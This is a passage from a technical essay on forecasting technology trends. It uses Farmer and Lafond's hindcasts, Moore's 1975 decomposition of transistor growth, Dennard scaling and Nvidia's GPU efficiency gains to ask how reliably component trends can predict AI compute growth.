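Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data but conclude that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their forecasts made no allowance for breaks, so the measured errors include the effects of any breaks. Errors shrank as the record length m rose from 4 to 16, about as much as they should if growth rates were constant. If growth rates had changed often, longer records would have stopped helping, because the older data would have described an outdated trend, and errors would have grown faster with the horizon than the formula predicts. The results are good evidence that a typical technology in the sample kept roughly the same rate for a decade or two.

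It is weaker evidence that breaks are small, since the error margins are wide enough to contain large ones. Suppose the growth rate of the transistor trend had halved just after the five-year forecast was made. Transistors would have become 3.5 times cheaper instead of 12 times, a shortfall of 0.54 OOMs, or 1.4 standard deviations. The outcome would still fall well inside the 95% range, so the forecast could fairly count as a statistical success even though a company that had planned on the twelvefold improvement would be in trouble.

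Breaks may also account for part of what the model treats as persistent shocks. The persistence parameter averages about 0.25 when measured directly in the individual series, but Farmer and Lafond had to raise it to 0.63 to match the larger forecast errors. Occasional breaks could explain some of this gap, but the series are too short to tell. There is also some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, as they would if slowdowns were more common than accelerations, but few of the series are long enough to test this.

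The design of the hindcasts also limits the error caused by any one break. Refitting the trend every year to the latest five annual changes removes the old growth rate from new forecasts within five years of a break. A single forecast for the next twenty years gets no such correction.

The choice of technologies also matters. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. That suits a study of improving technologies, but they applied the test to each full record, including the years they then hindcast. They could therefore have dropped a technology that improved for ten years and stalled for the next ten. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database comes from experience curves in the literature and isn't a representative sample. Researchers have less reason to publish a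 curve for a technology that didn't improve.

The sample is also narrow. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 series, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of many of the chemicals' raw materials.

Nearly every series is a single price or unit cost with no record of its components, which is the most serious limitation for composite trends. The solar series, for instance, tracks the price of modules, which *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* describes as a shrinking share of the total cost of solar power. Some of the 53 trends probably did lose a component, but nobody can identify these and compare them with the rest. The hindcasts therefore measure how accurate forecasts are when the forecaster knows nothing about the components.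 A forecaster who knows that one component has stopped can't assume the same accuracy.

AI's inputs also grow faster than almost anything in these collections. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.36 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year and effective compute by about 1. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies. More than 60% of the rates were below 12.5% a year, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020). A few were very high, but patent-based estimates can be far off. Triulzi and Magee's estimate for electronic computation is 102% a year, while the measured rate is 33%.

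Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve more erratically. Across the 53 series, K rose by about 0.76 OOMs for every additional OOM of yearly growth. If training compute followed this pattern, its yearly noise would be about 0.4 OOMs, and a five-year forecast from ten years of data would have a standard deviation of 1.4 OOMs, a factor of about 25. Compute may well be steadier, because developers plan their budgets and data centres in advance. But a growing budget resembles growing production more than a falling cost, and exploratory work by Farmer and Lafond suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential path.

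### How long a break stays hidden

A simple formula gives the time a break needs to stand out from the noise. If growth falls by D OOMs a year, a technology is nD OOMs behind its old trend after n years, while the accumulated noise is about K√n. The shortfall reaches twice the noise when nD = 2K√n, which gives

n = (2K/D)².

Halving the noise cuts the wait to a quarter, and so does doubling the size of the break.

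If the growth rate of the transistor trend halves, D is 0.109 OOMs a year. With K = 0.104, the ratio 2K/D is 1.9, and the break takes 3.7 years to reach the threshold. The price of solar modules fell by 0.043 OOMs a year, with K = 0.065. If that rate halves, D is 0.022, the ratio is 6, and the break takes 36 years to reach the threshold. Solar prices were less noisy than transistor prices, but their trend was so much slower that losing half of it would take decades to detect.

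The table applies the two formulas to Farmer and Lafond's figures, converted to OOMs. The forecast errors are one standard deviation, based on ten years of data and corrected for persistent shocks. The waits are calculated without that correction.

| Technology | Growth, OOMs a year | Yearly noise K, OOMs | Error of a five-year forecast | Years to notice a halving of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
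| Transistors | 0.217 | 0.104 | factor of 2.4 | 4 |
| Hard disks | 0.252 | 0.139 | factor of 3.2 | 5 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.195 | 0.165 | factor of 4 | 11 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.365 | 0.360 | factor of 20 | 16 |
| Solar modules | 0.043 | 0.065 | factor of 1.7 | 36 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.009 | 0.035 | factor of 1.3 | over 200 |

These waits are optimistic. After n years the average shortfall has only just reached the threshold, so there is an even chance that the observed shortfall is still below it. Persistent shocks nearly double the variance of the noise, which nearly doubles the wait, to about seven years for transistors.

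The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the old growth rate exactly. If the observer has estimated it from m yearly changes, the noise to beat is the full forecast error, and the wait becomes

N/(1 − N/m), where N = (2K/D)².

With nine changes on record, the wait for transistors rises from 3.7 years to 6.2. If N is larger than m, the shortfall never reaches twice the error, because the old trend was too uncertain. For solar modules, N is 36 and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, so by this standard a halving of the solar trend would never be detected.

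In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records from distributors' catalogues to track the best available electronic components year by year. For 29 measures of performance, they marked every year in which the best products improved by more than 0.1 OOMs. Of the 63 bursts of progress, 49 lasted a single year. In the three-year periods that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average. This suggests that flat years are normal in a healthy trend, and that one or two of them are weak evidence that it has broken.

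*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also looks for breaks in a trend, in this case AI's own progress. It combines results from many AI benchmarks into one index of capability and looks for changes in the index's slope. The best fit puts a break in April 2024, when progress sped up from 0.352 to 0.689 index points a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the doubling that the study had set as its threshold for an acceleration. A high threshold prevents false alarms, but here it came close to ruling out a change that a separate measure, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, also suggests.

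Tracking the components can reveal a break sooner than tracking the total. Suppose the total is the product of A and B, whose shocks are independent. When A's trend stops, growth in A and in the total falls by the same number of OOMs a year, but the total contains B's noise as well as A's. The time a break takes to show is proportional to the square of the noise, K², so if A and B are equally noisy, the break shows in A in half the time. The advantage is greater when A is less noisy than B. If the noise is 0.05 OOMs in A and 0.19 in B, and growth falls by 0.2 OOMs a year, the break takes about four years to show in the total but shows in A's next yearly figure. If the total is instead a sum of costs, it at first loses only a fraction of the growth that A has lost, so the break takes even longer to show.

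More data can also mislead. A forecaster who checks ten independent components has about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one that is two standard deviations below its trend by luck. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in 204 measures of performance from four facts about each measure's history, then added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, such as competition between manufacturers. The forecasts got worse in 15 of 19 test years. Advances that the larger model rated 30% to 40% likely happened only 10% of the time. Market indicators aren't factors that multiply to give the total, as components are, so this doesn't directly test whether watching components helps, but it suggests that forecasters shouldn't treat every extra series as a signal.

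Component trends help forecasts only if researchers can measure each component well and independently. If someone calculates component B by dividing the total by component A, overestimating A makes B look too small, so a measurement error in A can look like a stall in B. Estimates of algorithmic progress in AI are vulnerable to this error whenever researchers infer them from the progress that hardware doesn't explain.

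## Case study: transistor counts after 1975

In 1975, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore split the growth in the number of parts on a chip into three components. He argued that one was nearly exhausted and forecast how fast the total would grow without it. The twenty years of data that followed make this the clearest historical test of forecasting a trend by adding up its components with one left out.

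### Where the growth had come from

Moore was checking a forecast he had made in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He had observed that circuits were cheapest to make with about 50 parts (transistors, resistors and the like) on a chip. That number had been doubling every year, so he extended the trend and predicted 65,000 parts by 1975. The most complex chip he could plot for that year, a memory chip holding 16,384 bits, had about 32,000.

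In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) identified two measurable causes of 16 years of growth in the number of parts per chip. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959, and the lines on them had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Halving the width of lines and gaps fits four times as many parts into the same area, and the fitted trend in line width gave a 32-fold gain in density over the 16 years.

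Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but doubling every year for 16 years gives a 65,536-fold increase. Moore credited the missing factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had learned to shrink the barriers that isolate neighbouring components and to use more of the chip's surface for working components.

| Component | Gain, 1959–1975 | OOMs | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
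| Chip area | 20 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Cleverness | 100 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Parts per chip | 65,000 | 4.8 | 0.30 |

Moore then considered how much further each component trend could go. Defects limited chip area, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, but he saw nothing fundamental about these defects and expected manufacturers to keep reducing them as long as it was profitable. Lines could also become much finer. Individual transistors smaller than a micrometre already worked, and narrowing lines from 5 micrometres to 1 would raise density 25-fold, enough for about 15 more years at the old rate.

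By contrast, cleverness had little left to add. The 1975 memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores bits as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of closely spaced electrodes. The parts inside the array need no contacts of their own, so the chip had almost no unused area left to remove. Moore estimated that cleverness could add at most another factor of four (0.6 OOMs), as much as it had been adding every five years.

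Without cleverness, 2.8 of the 4.8 OOMs of growth remain. Over 16 years, that is 0.175 OOMs a year, or about 50%, so the number of parts doubles every 1.7 years instead of every year.

### The forecast he published

In a slightly different published forecast, Moore wrote that the slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains both changes. On Moore's graph, area and finer lines accounted for about 60% of the growth, which would give a doubling every 1.7 years. He didn't trust the data that far, so he rounded the share down to half, which gives two years.

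Moore put the slowdown later in his forecast because, as he wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), "I knew too much" about Intel's plans. Intel was almost ready to announce a 64-kilobit CCD memory and was developing a 256-kilobit one, and he expected them to keep the industry on the old trend for a few more years. Neither reached the market. Engineers found that alpha particles from a chip's own packaging could wipe out stored bits, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them.

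The next table compares forecasts that start from the 1975 chip's roughly 32,000 parts with actual memory chips. It counts two parts per bit, as Moore did for the CCD. The 1979 chip is the 64-kilobit DRAM, which reached the market three years later than the old trend implied, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003). The 1995 chip is the 64-megabit DRAM, which Moore expected to go on sale in 1995 or 1996.

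| Forecast made in 1975 | Parts in 1979 | Parts in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 520,000 | 34 billion |
| Every year until 1980, then every two years (as published) | 520,000 | 190 million |
| Chip area and finer lines only | 165,000 | 105 million |
| Every two years from 1975 | 130,000 | 34 million |
| Actual memory chips | 130,000 | 134 million |

The sum of the two remaining components is within about 30% of the actual transistor count in both 1979 and 1995. The published forecast is four times too high in 1979. It looks fairly accurate again by 1995, but only because it predicted a slowdown that was too late and then too strong, and these two errors nearly cancelled out.

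Moore drew the same conclusion from the whole series of chips. The growth rate of transistor counts had changed immediately, and the new rate was very close to the combined effect of larger chip area and finer lines. Line widths had kept shrinking at almost exactly the same exponential rate for 35 years. Chip area had grown a little more slowly than before, though the difference was within the error of the data.

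Moore took some time to see the change. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?* (January 1979), he still expected the slope to change "at about the present time", although by his later account it had changed four years earlier. Each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, so the record rose in jumps of 0.6 OOMs. The shortfall grew by 0.13 OOMs a year, so it took nearly five years to equal one missing generation, and until then it was easy to mistake for a late product.

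### Cleverness slowed but did not stop

Other measurements show somewhat faster growth after the break. Meindl's *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond* extends the decomposition to the early 1980s and places the break in 1972 or 1973. Cleverness multiplied the number of parts 21-fold per decade before the break but only 2.1-fold per decade afterwards, a drop from 0.13 to 0.03 OOMs a year. Area and finer lines continued at their old rates, and the total after the break grew by 59% a year, doubling about every 18 months.

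Meindl's figure of 2.1 is a remainder, so it includes the errors in the other figures, but separate data suggest a similar result. Mollick (2006) plotted 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months, or 0.14 OOMs a year. If lines became finer at Moore's rate, that accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14. The remaining 0.05 roughly matches the contribution from cleverness at Meindl's slower rate.

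The failure of CCDs probably explains why some room for clever design remained. Moore had calculated the limit for CCDs, the most tightly packed kind of chip, but the industry then used DRAMs for memory instead. DRAMs packed their parts less tightly, so their designers could still save space, and the limit that was correct for CCDs was a little too strict for DRAMs.

Semiconductor Digest also gives a doubling time of about 18 months but attributes it to area and finer lines together growing by nearly 60% a year instead of 50%. This seems to confuse a growth rate with a share. Moore read off his graph that the two components contributed 60% of the annual doubling, measured in orders of magnitude, which is growth of 52% a year.

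IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) reports that logic chips such as microprocessors doubled their transistor counts about every two years from the early 1970s, and memory chips about every 18 months because their repeating cells are easier to design. So the rounded forecast that was too low for memory was about right for processors, partly because someone has to design each chip and find buyers for it, a factor the decomposition left out.

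In 1979, Moore saw the difficulty of designing complex chips and finding uses for them as a serious constraint. The effort needed to define and design a complex chip was doubling every two and two-thirds years, and apart from memory he had no idea what customers would do with a million transistors. The industry had also had trouble between 1965 and 1968 thinking of products that used as many parts as it could make, and Moore's graph has no points for those years. Mollick objects that the line would look much less regular if Moore had included the simpler chips of the time. The objection is fair if the line is supposed to describe typical chips, but Moore meant it to show the most that manufacturers could sell at a given time, and the three component trends explain only that upper limit.

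### Why the sum worked

The number of parts on a chip is by definition the product of its three components, so Moore did not have to assume how they combine. He had direct measurements of the two he projected. He calculated the third, cleverness, as what remained after accounting for the other two, so its value was uncertain. Using the 32,000 parts on the real 1975 chip instead of the 65,000 on the trend line would have made it a factor of 50 instead of 100. This hardly mattered, because he was about to drop cleverness from the forecast. If he had needed to project it and drop one of the others, the forecast would have been uncertain by the same factor.

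Moore could estimate the limit of gains from design cleverness without waiting for growth to slow. Designers can remove unused area only once, so the remaining gains depended on how much of the chip was still empty. Few components of a technology trend have a limit that is so easy to see.

The break also allows an estimate of the coupling between components. On Meindl's figures, growth from cleverness fell by 0.10 OOMs a year, while area and finer lines both stayed close to their old trends, so the coupling was near zero. If area and finer lines had together lost half an OOM for each OOM lost from cleverness, their growth would have fallen by 0.05 OOMs a year, and by 1995 chips would have had roughly a tenth as many parts as they did. The near-zero coupling makes physical sense, because squeezing out the gaps between transistors doesn't help anyone draw a finer line or make a cleaner wafer.

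There is no sign of substitution in the first two decades either. Manufacturers eventually began shrinking line widths faster, moving from a new generation every three years to one every two, but this came too late to have been a response to the end of gains from cleverness. Moore attributes it to companies trying to get ahead of competitors who had all recognised the same three-year pattern.

Moore's method succeeded with the component that was easiest to separate from the others. Chip area and finer lines were probably less independent of each other, because both relied on better optical equipment and fewer defects. A speck too small to damage a wide line can ruin a narrow one. If progress against defects had stalled in 1975, both components would have slowed, and a forecaster who removed only the contribution from chip area would have been too optimistic.

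### How much weight one success can bear

The accuracy was partly luck. If the number of parts on a chip had been as noisy as the price of a transistor, Farmer and Lafond's error formula implies that a 20-year forecast from 16 years of data would typically miss by 0.7 OOMs, a factor of five, even with no break in the trend. The two-component sum missed by 0.1 OOMs. Part counts may well be steadier than prices, since they don't swing with supply and demand, but one accurate forecast isn't enough to show that the method is good.

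Moore also chose the most accurate version of his forecast after he knew the answer. This objection would be stronger if he had had many versions to choose from or had adjusted the rates. The corrected line uses only figures printed in 1975, and any reader of that paper could have multiplied 20 by 32 and drawn it.

Mollick suggests that the trend may have been self-fulfilling because firms came to plan production around it. This could help explain why line widths kept shrinking on schedule in later decades, especially after the industry began publishing formal roadmaps in 1994. It is a poor explanation for the years just after 1975, because Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his forecast at the time. If manufacturers had been trying to meet it, they would also have aimed for another five years of annual doubling.

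Moore later applied the same method to the next component trend, the narrowing of lines on the chip. In *Moore's Law extended*, an interview in Semiconductor Digest, he said that if lines could get no finer, only larger chips would be left, and the number of transistors would double every four or five years. His original rate for chip area gives a doubling time of 3.7 years. Shrinking continued for a long time, and in the decade before 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum, the area of a transistor was still falling by about 25% a year.

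The 1975 forecast also covered only how many parts would fit on a chip. Their performance depended on other things, including the rule that smaller transistors run faster without using more power per unit of area. That rule broke down in the 2000s, while transistor counts kept rising.

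## Case study: processors and AI chips since the mid-2000s

A processor's speed depends on how many transistors it has, how fast they switch, and how much useful work designers get out of each switching event. For about thirty years, shrinking transistors increased both their number and their speed, but clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Their rule, Dennard scaling, is to divide every length and voltage by the same factor, S. In a typical chip generation, lengths shrink by 30%, so S is about 1.4. Kogge (2011) derives the consequences step by step in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*.

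A transistor's control electrode, the gate, stores charge like a capacitor. Its capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation under it, so C falls by a factor of S²/S = S. With less charge to move, the transistor switches faster, and the chip's clock can run S times as fast. Each on-off cycle uses energy CV², where V is the supply voltage, so the energy per cycle falls by a factor of S³. With S times as many cycles per second, power per transistor falls by a factor of S². The same area now holds S² times as many transistors, so power per unit of area stays the same.

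The table gives the changes over one generation, first under Dennard's rule and then with the voltage fixed.

| Change per generation (S = 1.4) | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
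| Power per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If voltage stops falling while clock speed keeps rising, a chip's power density doubles every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, power density rises by 40% per generation if all the transistors stay as active as before.

The supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above it. Below the threshold a little current still flows, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the energy barrier. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it grows depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, which is about 0.026 volts at room temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor.

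Horowitz, Alon and colleagues calculate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that cutting leakage a hundredfold requires raising the threshold voltage by about 0.16 volts, so each 0.08 volts changes leakage by a factor of ten. In their example, a 90-nanometre circuit (chip generations are named after the nominal size of their features) running at 1 volt has a best threshold of 0.18 volts. Halving that threshold, as two more generations of Dennard scaling would require, would multiply the leakage by more than ten. Designers therefore stopped lowering the threshold, after which they could cut the supply voltage only by giving up speed. From the 130-nanometre generation onward, the supply voltage fell slowly or not at all.

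Manufacturers had resolved an earlier power crisis in the 1980s by switching from nMOS chips, which were using more and more power, to CMOS, a design that cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. The reduction was large enough that they didn't need to lower the voltage for four chip generations. In the 2000s they had no similar replacement ready.

### Two components of clock speed

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's joint roadmap, splits the growth of clock speed into two components. The highest clock speed had doubled with each generation. Faster transistors and less work per clock cycle had each contributed a factor of about 1.4, or 0.15 OOMs.

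Designers reduced the work per cycle by pipelining, which splits the handling of each instruction into stages, like an assembly line. Every stage passes its work along at each tick of the clock, so using more and shorter stages lets the clock tick faster. Engineers measure the length of a stage in gate delays, the time one simple logic gate takes to drive four others like it. A cycle lasted 32 gate delays in the 180-nanometre generation and 26 in the 130-nanometre generation.

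Engineers could calculate this component's limit, as Moore had done for circuit cleverness. A cycle has to be long enough to add two 64-bit numbers or read from the nearest memory, which takes about 14 to 16 gate delays. Shortening the cycle from 26 gate delays to 16 would make the clock only 1.6 times faster, and after that only faster transistors could increase its speed.

Moore's method of leaving out the exhausted component would therefore have predicted that clock speeds would grow by a factor of 1.4 per generation, or 2.8 over the three steps from the 90- to the 32-nanometre generation. Clock speeds instead stayed roughly flat, even though logic gates kept getting faster, as Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found in *CPU DB* (2012).

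The forecast would have failed because both components used power. A faster clock uses more power whether the speed comes from quicker transistors or shorter pipeline stages. Once chips reached the limit of what cheap cooling could handle, designers went back to longer stages, which need less energy for the same work. The longest pipelines, in Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004, had more than thirty stages. Shortening them lowered the clock speed, and faster transistors took years to make up the difference. The two components shared a power budget, though they had looked independent before chips reached its limit.

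### What the CPU DB study measured

Danowitz and colleagues collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, covering forty years. To separate manufacturing from design, they estimated how fast each processor would run if its maker had used a newer process. They assumed that its clock would speed up in proportion to the improvement in gate delay, and that it would have enough extra on-chip memory to keep the share of time it spent waiting for main memory the same. They credited the remaining difference between old and new processors to design and software.

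Manufacturing and design contributed nearly equally to processor speed. Since Intel's 80386 of 1985, design and software had made processors about 100 times faster, which implies a total gain of about 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude. The design figure is the gain left over after accounting for manufacturing, so it includes some improvements that have little to do with processors. On one program in the standard test suite, for example, better compilers (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) raised scores 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

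Shorter pipeline stages were an important part of design's contribution to clock speed. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speed had risen only as fast as gate speed, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz instead of several gigahertz.

Power paid for much of this. Voltage had never fallen as fast as Dennard's rule required. It stayed at 5 volts until the 0.6-micrometre generation, and then fell roughly with the square root of feature size. From the 80386 to the Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller, voltage fell fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. Capacitance per unit of area rises as features shrink, so power density should have increased by

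16 × 200 / 4² = 200 times.

The actual increase up to 2005 was a little over 32-fold. Designers had avoided a larger increase with methods such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle parts of the chip. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that these methods cut a chip's power about eightfold. Designers then lost two ways of controlling power at about the same time, as these savings levelled off and voltage stopped falling.

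Other component trends continued. Transistors kept shrinking, and from the 90-nanometre generation onward, manufacturers introduced a new process about every two years, more often than before. Single processors also kept doing more per clock cycle. But the average transistor began to take up more space relative to the smallest feature, which after 2005 left density at about half of what shrinking features alone would have achieved. Danowitz and colleagues suspect that the causes were stricter design rules and a smaller share of tightly packed memory.

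### Growth rates after the break

The textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson tracks the speed of the fastest single processor on a standard set of programs. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University extend the series into the late 2010s.

| Period | Growth per year | OOMs a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1980s | 25% | 0.10 | 3.1 years |
| Mid-1980s to 2003 | 52% | 0.18 | 1.7 years |
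| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 0.09 | 3.3 years |
| From 2011 | 12% | 0.05 | 6 years |
| Late 2010s | 3–4% | 0.01–0.02 | about 20 years |

Hennessy and Patterson attribute the 25% annual growth in processor performance mostly to better manufacturing and the rise to 52% to better design. On a logarithmic scale, this attributes 53% of the growth after the mid-1980s to manufacturing and 47% to design, which agrees well with CPU DB.

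After 2003, growth fell to almost exactly the old manufacturing-only rate. A forecaster who had subtracted the design component would have been right for eight years, but partly by accident, because design was still contributing and manufacturing no longer raised clock speeds as it had. From 2011, growth fell to half of the predicted rate and then to a sixth or less. Coupling can produce a delay like this, since designers could use up existing opportunities before the shortage of power fully limited them. The later slowdown also had other causes. Transistors were shrinking more slowly by the late 2010s, and designers were running out of instructions that a processor could carry out at the same time.

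Processors became 5.2 times faster in the eight years to 2011, improving by 23% a year. At 52% a year, they would have become 28 times faster, so the shortfall was 0.7 orders of magnitude.

### Several cores

Manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip, so they began putting several processors, called cores, on each one. This used the transistors better than building a bigger core. Under Pollack's rule, which Hill and Marty also assumed, doubling a core's transistors makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. Danowitz and colleagues measured about 1.3 times. But using the extra transistors for a second core can double the amount of work done, if the work divides evenly between the two.

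Two slower cores can also do more work than one fast core for the same power. In the talk *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, AMD engineer Naffziger compares one core with two that each run at 85% of its voltage and clock speed. Naffziger puts the pair's total power at the same level as the single core's and its performance at about 1.7 times as high. This slightly overstates the gain. Switching power varies with V² times the clock speed, so the two cores would use 2 × 0.85³ = 1.23 times as much. Keeping switching power constant requires reducing their voltage and clock speed to 79%, which lowers the pair's performance to about 1.6 times that of the single core.

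This saving depends on lowering the voltage. A chip already at its minimum voltage has to halve its clock speed to run two cores on the same power, so the two cores together do no more work than one core at full speed. Multiple cores were meant to make up for the end of Dennard scaling, but the same limit on voltage reduced their benefit.

Much software can't use the extra cores anyway. Naffziger calculates that if 10% of a program must run in sequence, the gain from eight cores falls by 41%, as Amdahl's law implies. Extra cores also need more data, and the power used to move it reduces the gain by about another 10%. Hennessy (2020) says Amdahl's law ended the "easy" period of multicore growth.

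Where work could be divided well among processors, total performance kept growing almost as fast as before. Kogge found that the ten fastest supercomputers continued to double their speed every year after 2004, while their clock speeds levelled off and their core counts rose sharply. Part of this growth came from buying more processors, though, which reflects higher spending as much as better technology.

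### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

AI is an even better match for parallel hardware. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of these multiplications can run at once. The network also tolerates small rounding errors. Nvidia originally designed its graphics processors (GPUs) to draw images, then adapted them to this work.

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, splits a decade of progress into components. For inference, the running of a trained model, the K20X chip from 2012 could perform about 3.9 trillion operations a second, and the H100 could perform 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally 2024) extends the series to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

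| Component | Gain up to the H100 | OOMs | Gain up to the B200 | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 1.2 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Chip area | – | – | 2 | 0.3 |
| Product | 1,000 | 3.0 | 4,800 | 3.7 |

The products are close to the totals, which rose by factors of 1,015 and about 5,080. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the 12.5 for complex instructions is exactly what is left after dividing 1,000 by the other three numbers, so it probably includes anything not counted in them.

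The figure for number formats can be checked separately. The K20X used 32 bits per number and the H100 uses 8. The energy and circuit area needed for a multiplication grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so multiplying numbers a quarter as long should take a sixteenth as much of each. Dally cites energy figures from Mark Horowitz of 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of 15.5. The ratio of circuit areas is 12.4.

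Manufacturing contributed only a factor of 2.5, although the chips went from a 28- to a 5-nanometre process. That is 0.04 of the total 0.3 OOMs a year. Nvidia's chips improved faster than single processors had in their best years, and very little of that improvement came from manufacturing, which had previously driven about half the growth.

This is substitution on a large scale, but it has narrow limits. The 1,000-fold gain compares 8-bit operations with more precise 32-bit ones, so the two figures are not directly comparable. On 16-bit numbers and without sparsity, the H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second, which reduces the gain to 250-fold. These gains do not speed up a program that needs exact arithmetic in a fixed sequence. It is also unclear how far the end of Dennard scaling caused the shift. Specialised AI chips would have been worth building even if clock speeds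 had continued to rise, because the demand for them came from neural networks.

Peak figures can also understate progress. Nvidia reported that speed on a standard set of training tasks rose by up to 6.7 times in two and a half years as the H100 replaced the A100, while peak speed rose 3.2 times. Better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster on these tasks.

### Components with an end

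Most of the components in Dally's list can't keep growing as transistor counts did. Number formats are one example. The B200 uses 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. Designers can halve that length only twice more, to a single bit, and models may lose too much accuracy before then. According to Dally, going from 8 bits to 4 doubled speed. At that rate, the two remaining steps would add 0.6 OOMs, half of what number formats contributed up to the H100.

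Gains from complex instructions are closer to running out. Before a chip calculates, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules however much arithmetic follows. For a single multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers, this overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. Nvidia introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cut the overhead to 16% of the arithmetic's energy. Removing the remaining overhead would cut energy use by only about a seventh.

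Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's scheme requires two of every four numbers in a block of the model to be zero, and it doubles the speed only for models that developers have pruned to fit. Skipping more would require models that work with even fewer nonzero numbers.

The mix of contributions is changing, as in the last step, from the H100 to the B200. Shorter numbers contributed a factor of 2 to the fivefold gain, more chip area another 2, and manufacturing 1.2. The B200 doubles the area by joining two chips, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can make. At the same 8-bit precision, it is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, or 1.25 times as fast per chip.

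Doubling the silicon area makes a product faster without making each operation much cheaper, because the customer pays for the extra silicon. Power use has grown too. By Dally's figures, speed rose 5,000-fold over the twelve years and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, so the newest product draws about four times as much power as the oldest. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) had found the same pattern in data on more than 4,000 processors and GPUs, with GPU performance rising partly through higher clock speeds, higher power limits and larger chips.

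Dally expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement. Hardware efficiency has grown by 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, so a further tenfold gain would sustain that pace for about four years. Dally also expects a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and more specialised models, but a forecaster who projects algorithmic efficiency separately has already counted this gain.

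New components could still appear. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* describes packaging several chips into one unit as a growing source of progress, but raises the possibility that such methods will show diminishing returns. Shrinking transistors, by contrast, gave a similar percentage gain every generation for decades. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* similarly describes each of the company's new processors as requiring engineers to invent something new.

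### Memory

Faster arithmetic helps only if memory can supply the numbers in time. Chips keep the numbers they will use soonest in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory that stores each bit in six transistors. The rest are in DRAM, which is slower but much denser. By Horowitz's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small nearby SRAM and 640 from DRAM, enough energy for 3,200 multiplications of 8-bit numbers.

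SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that an SRAM cell in N3E, a 3-nanometre process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, occupies 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in the company's 5-nanometre process. The cell was 5% smaller in a less widely used 3-nanometre version. TSMC advertised 1.6 to 1.7 times as many transistors per unit of area for chips as a whole.

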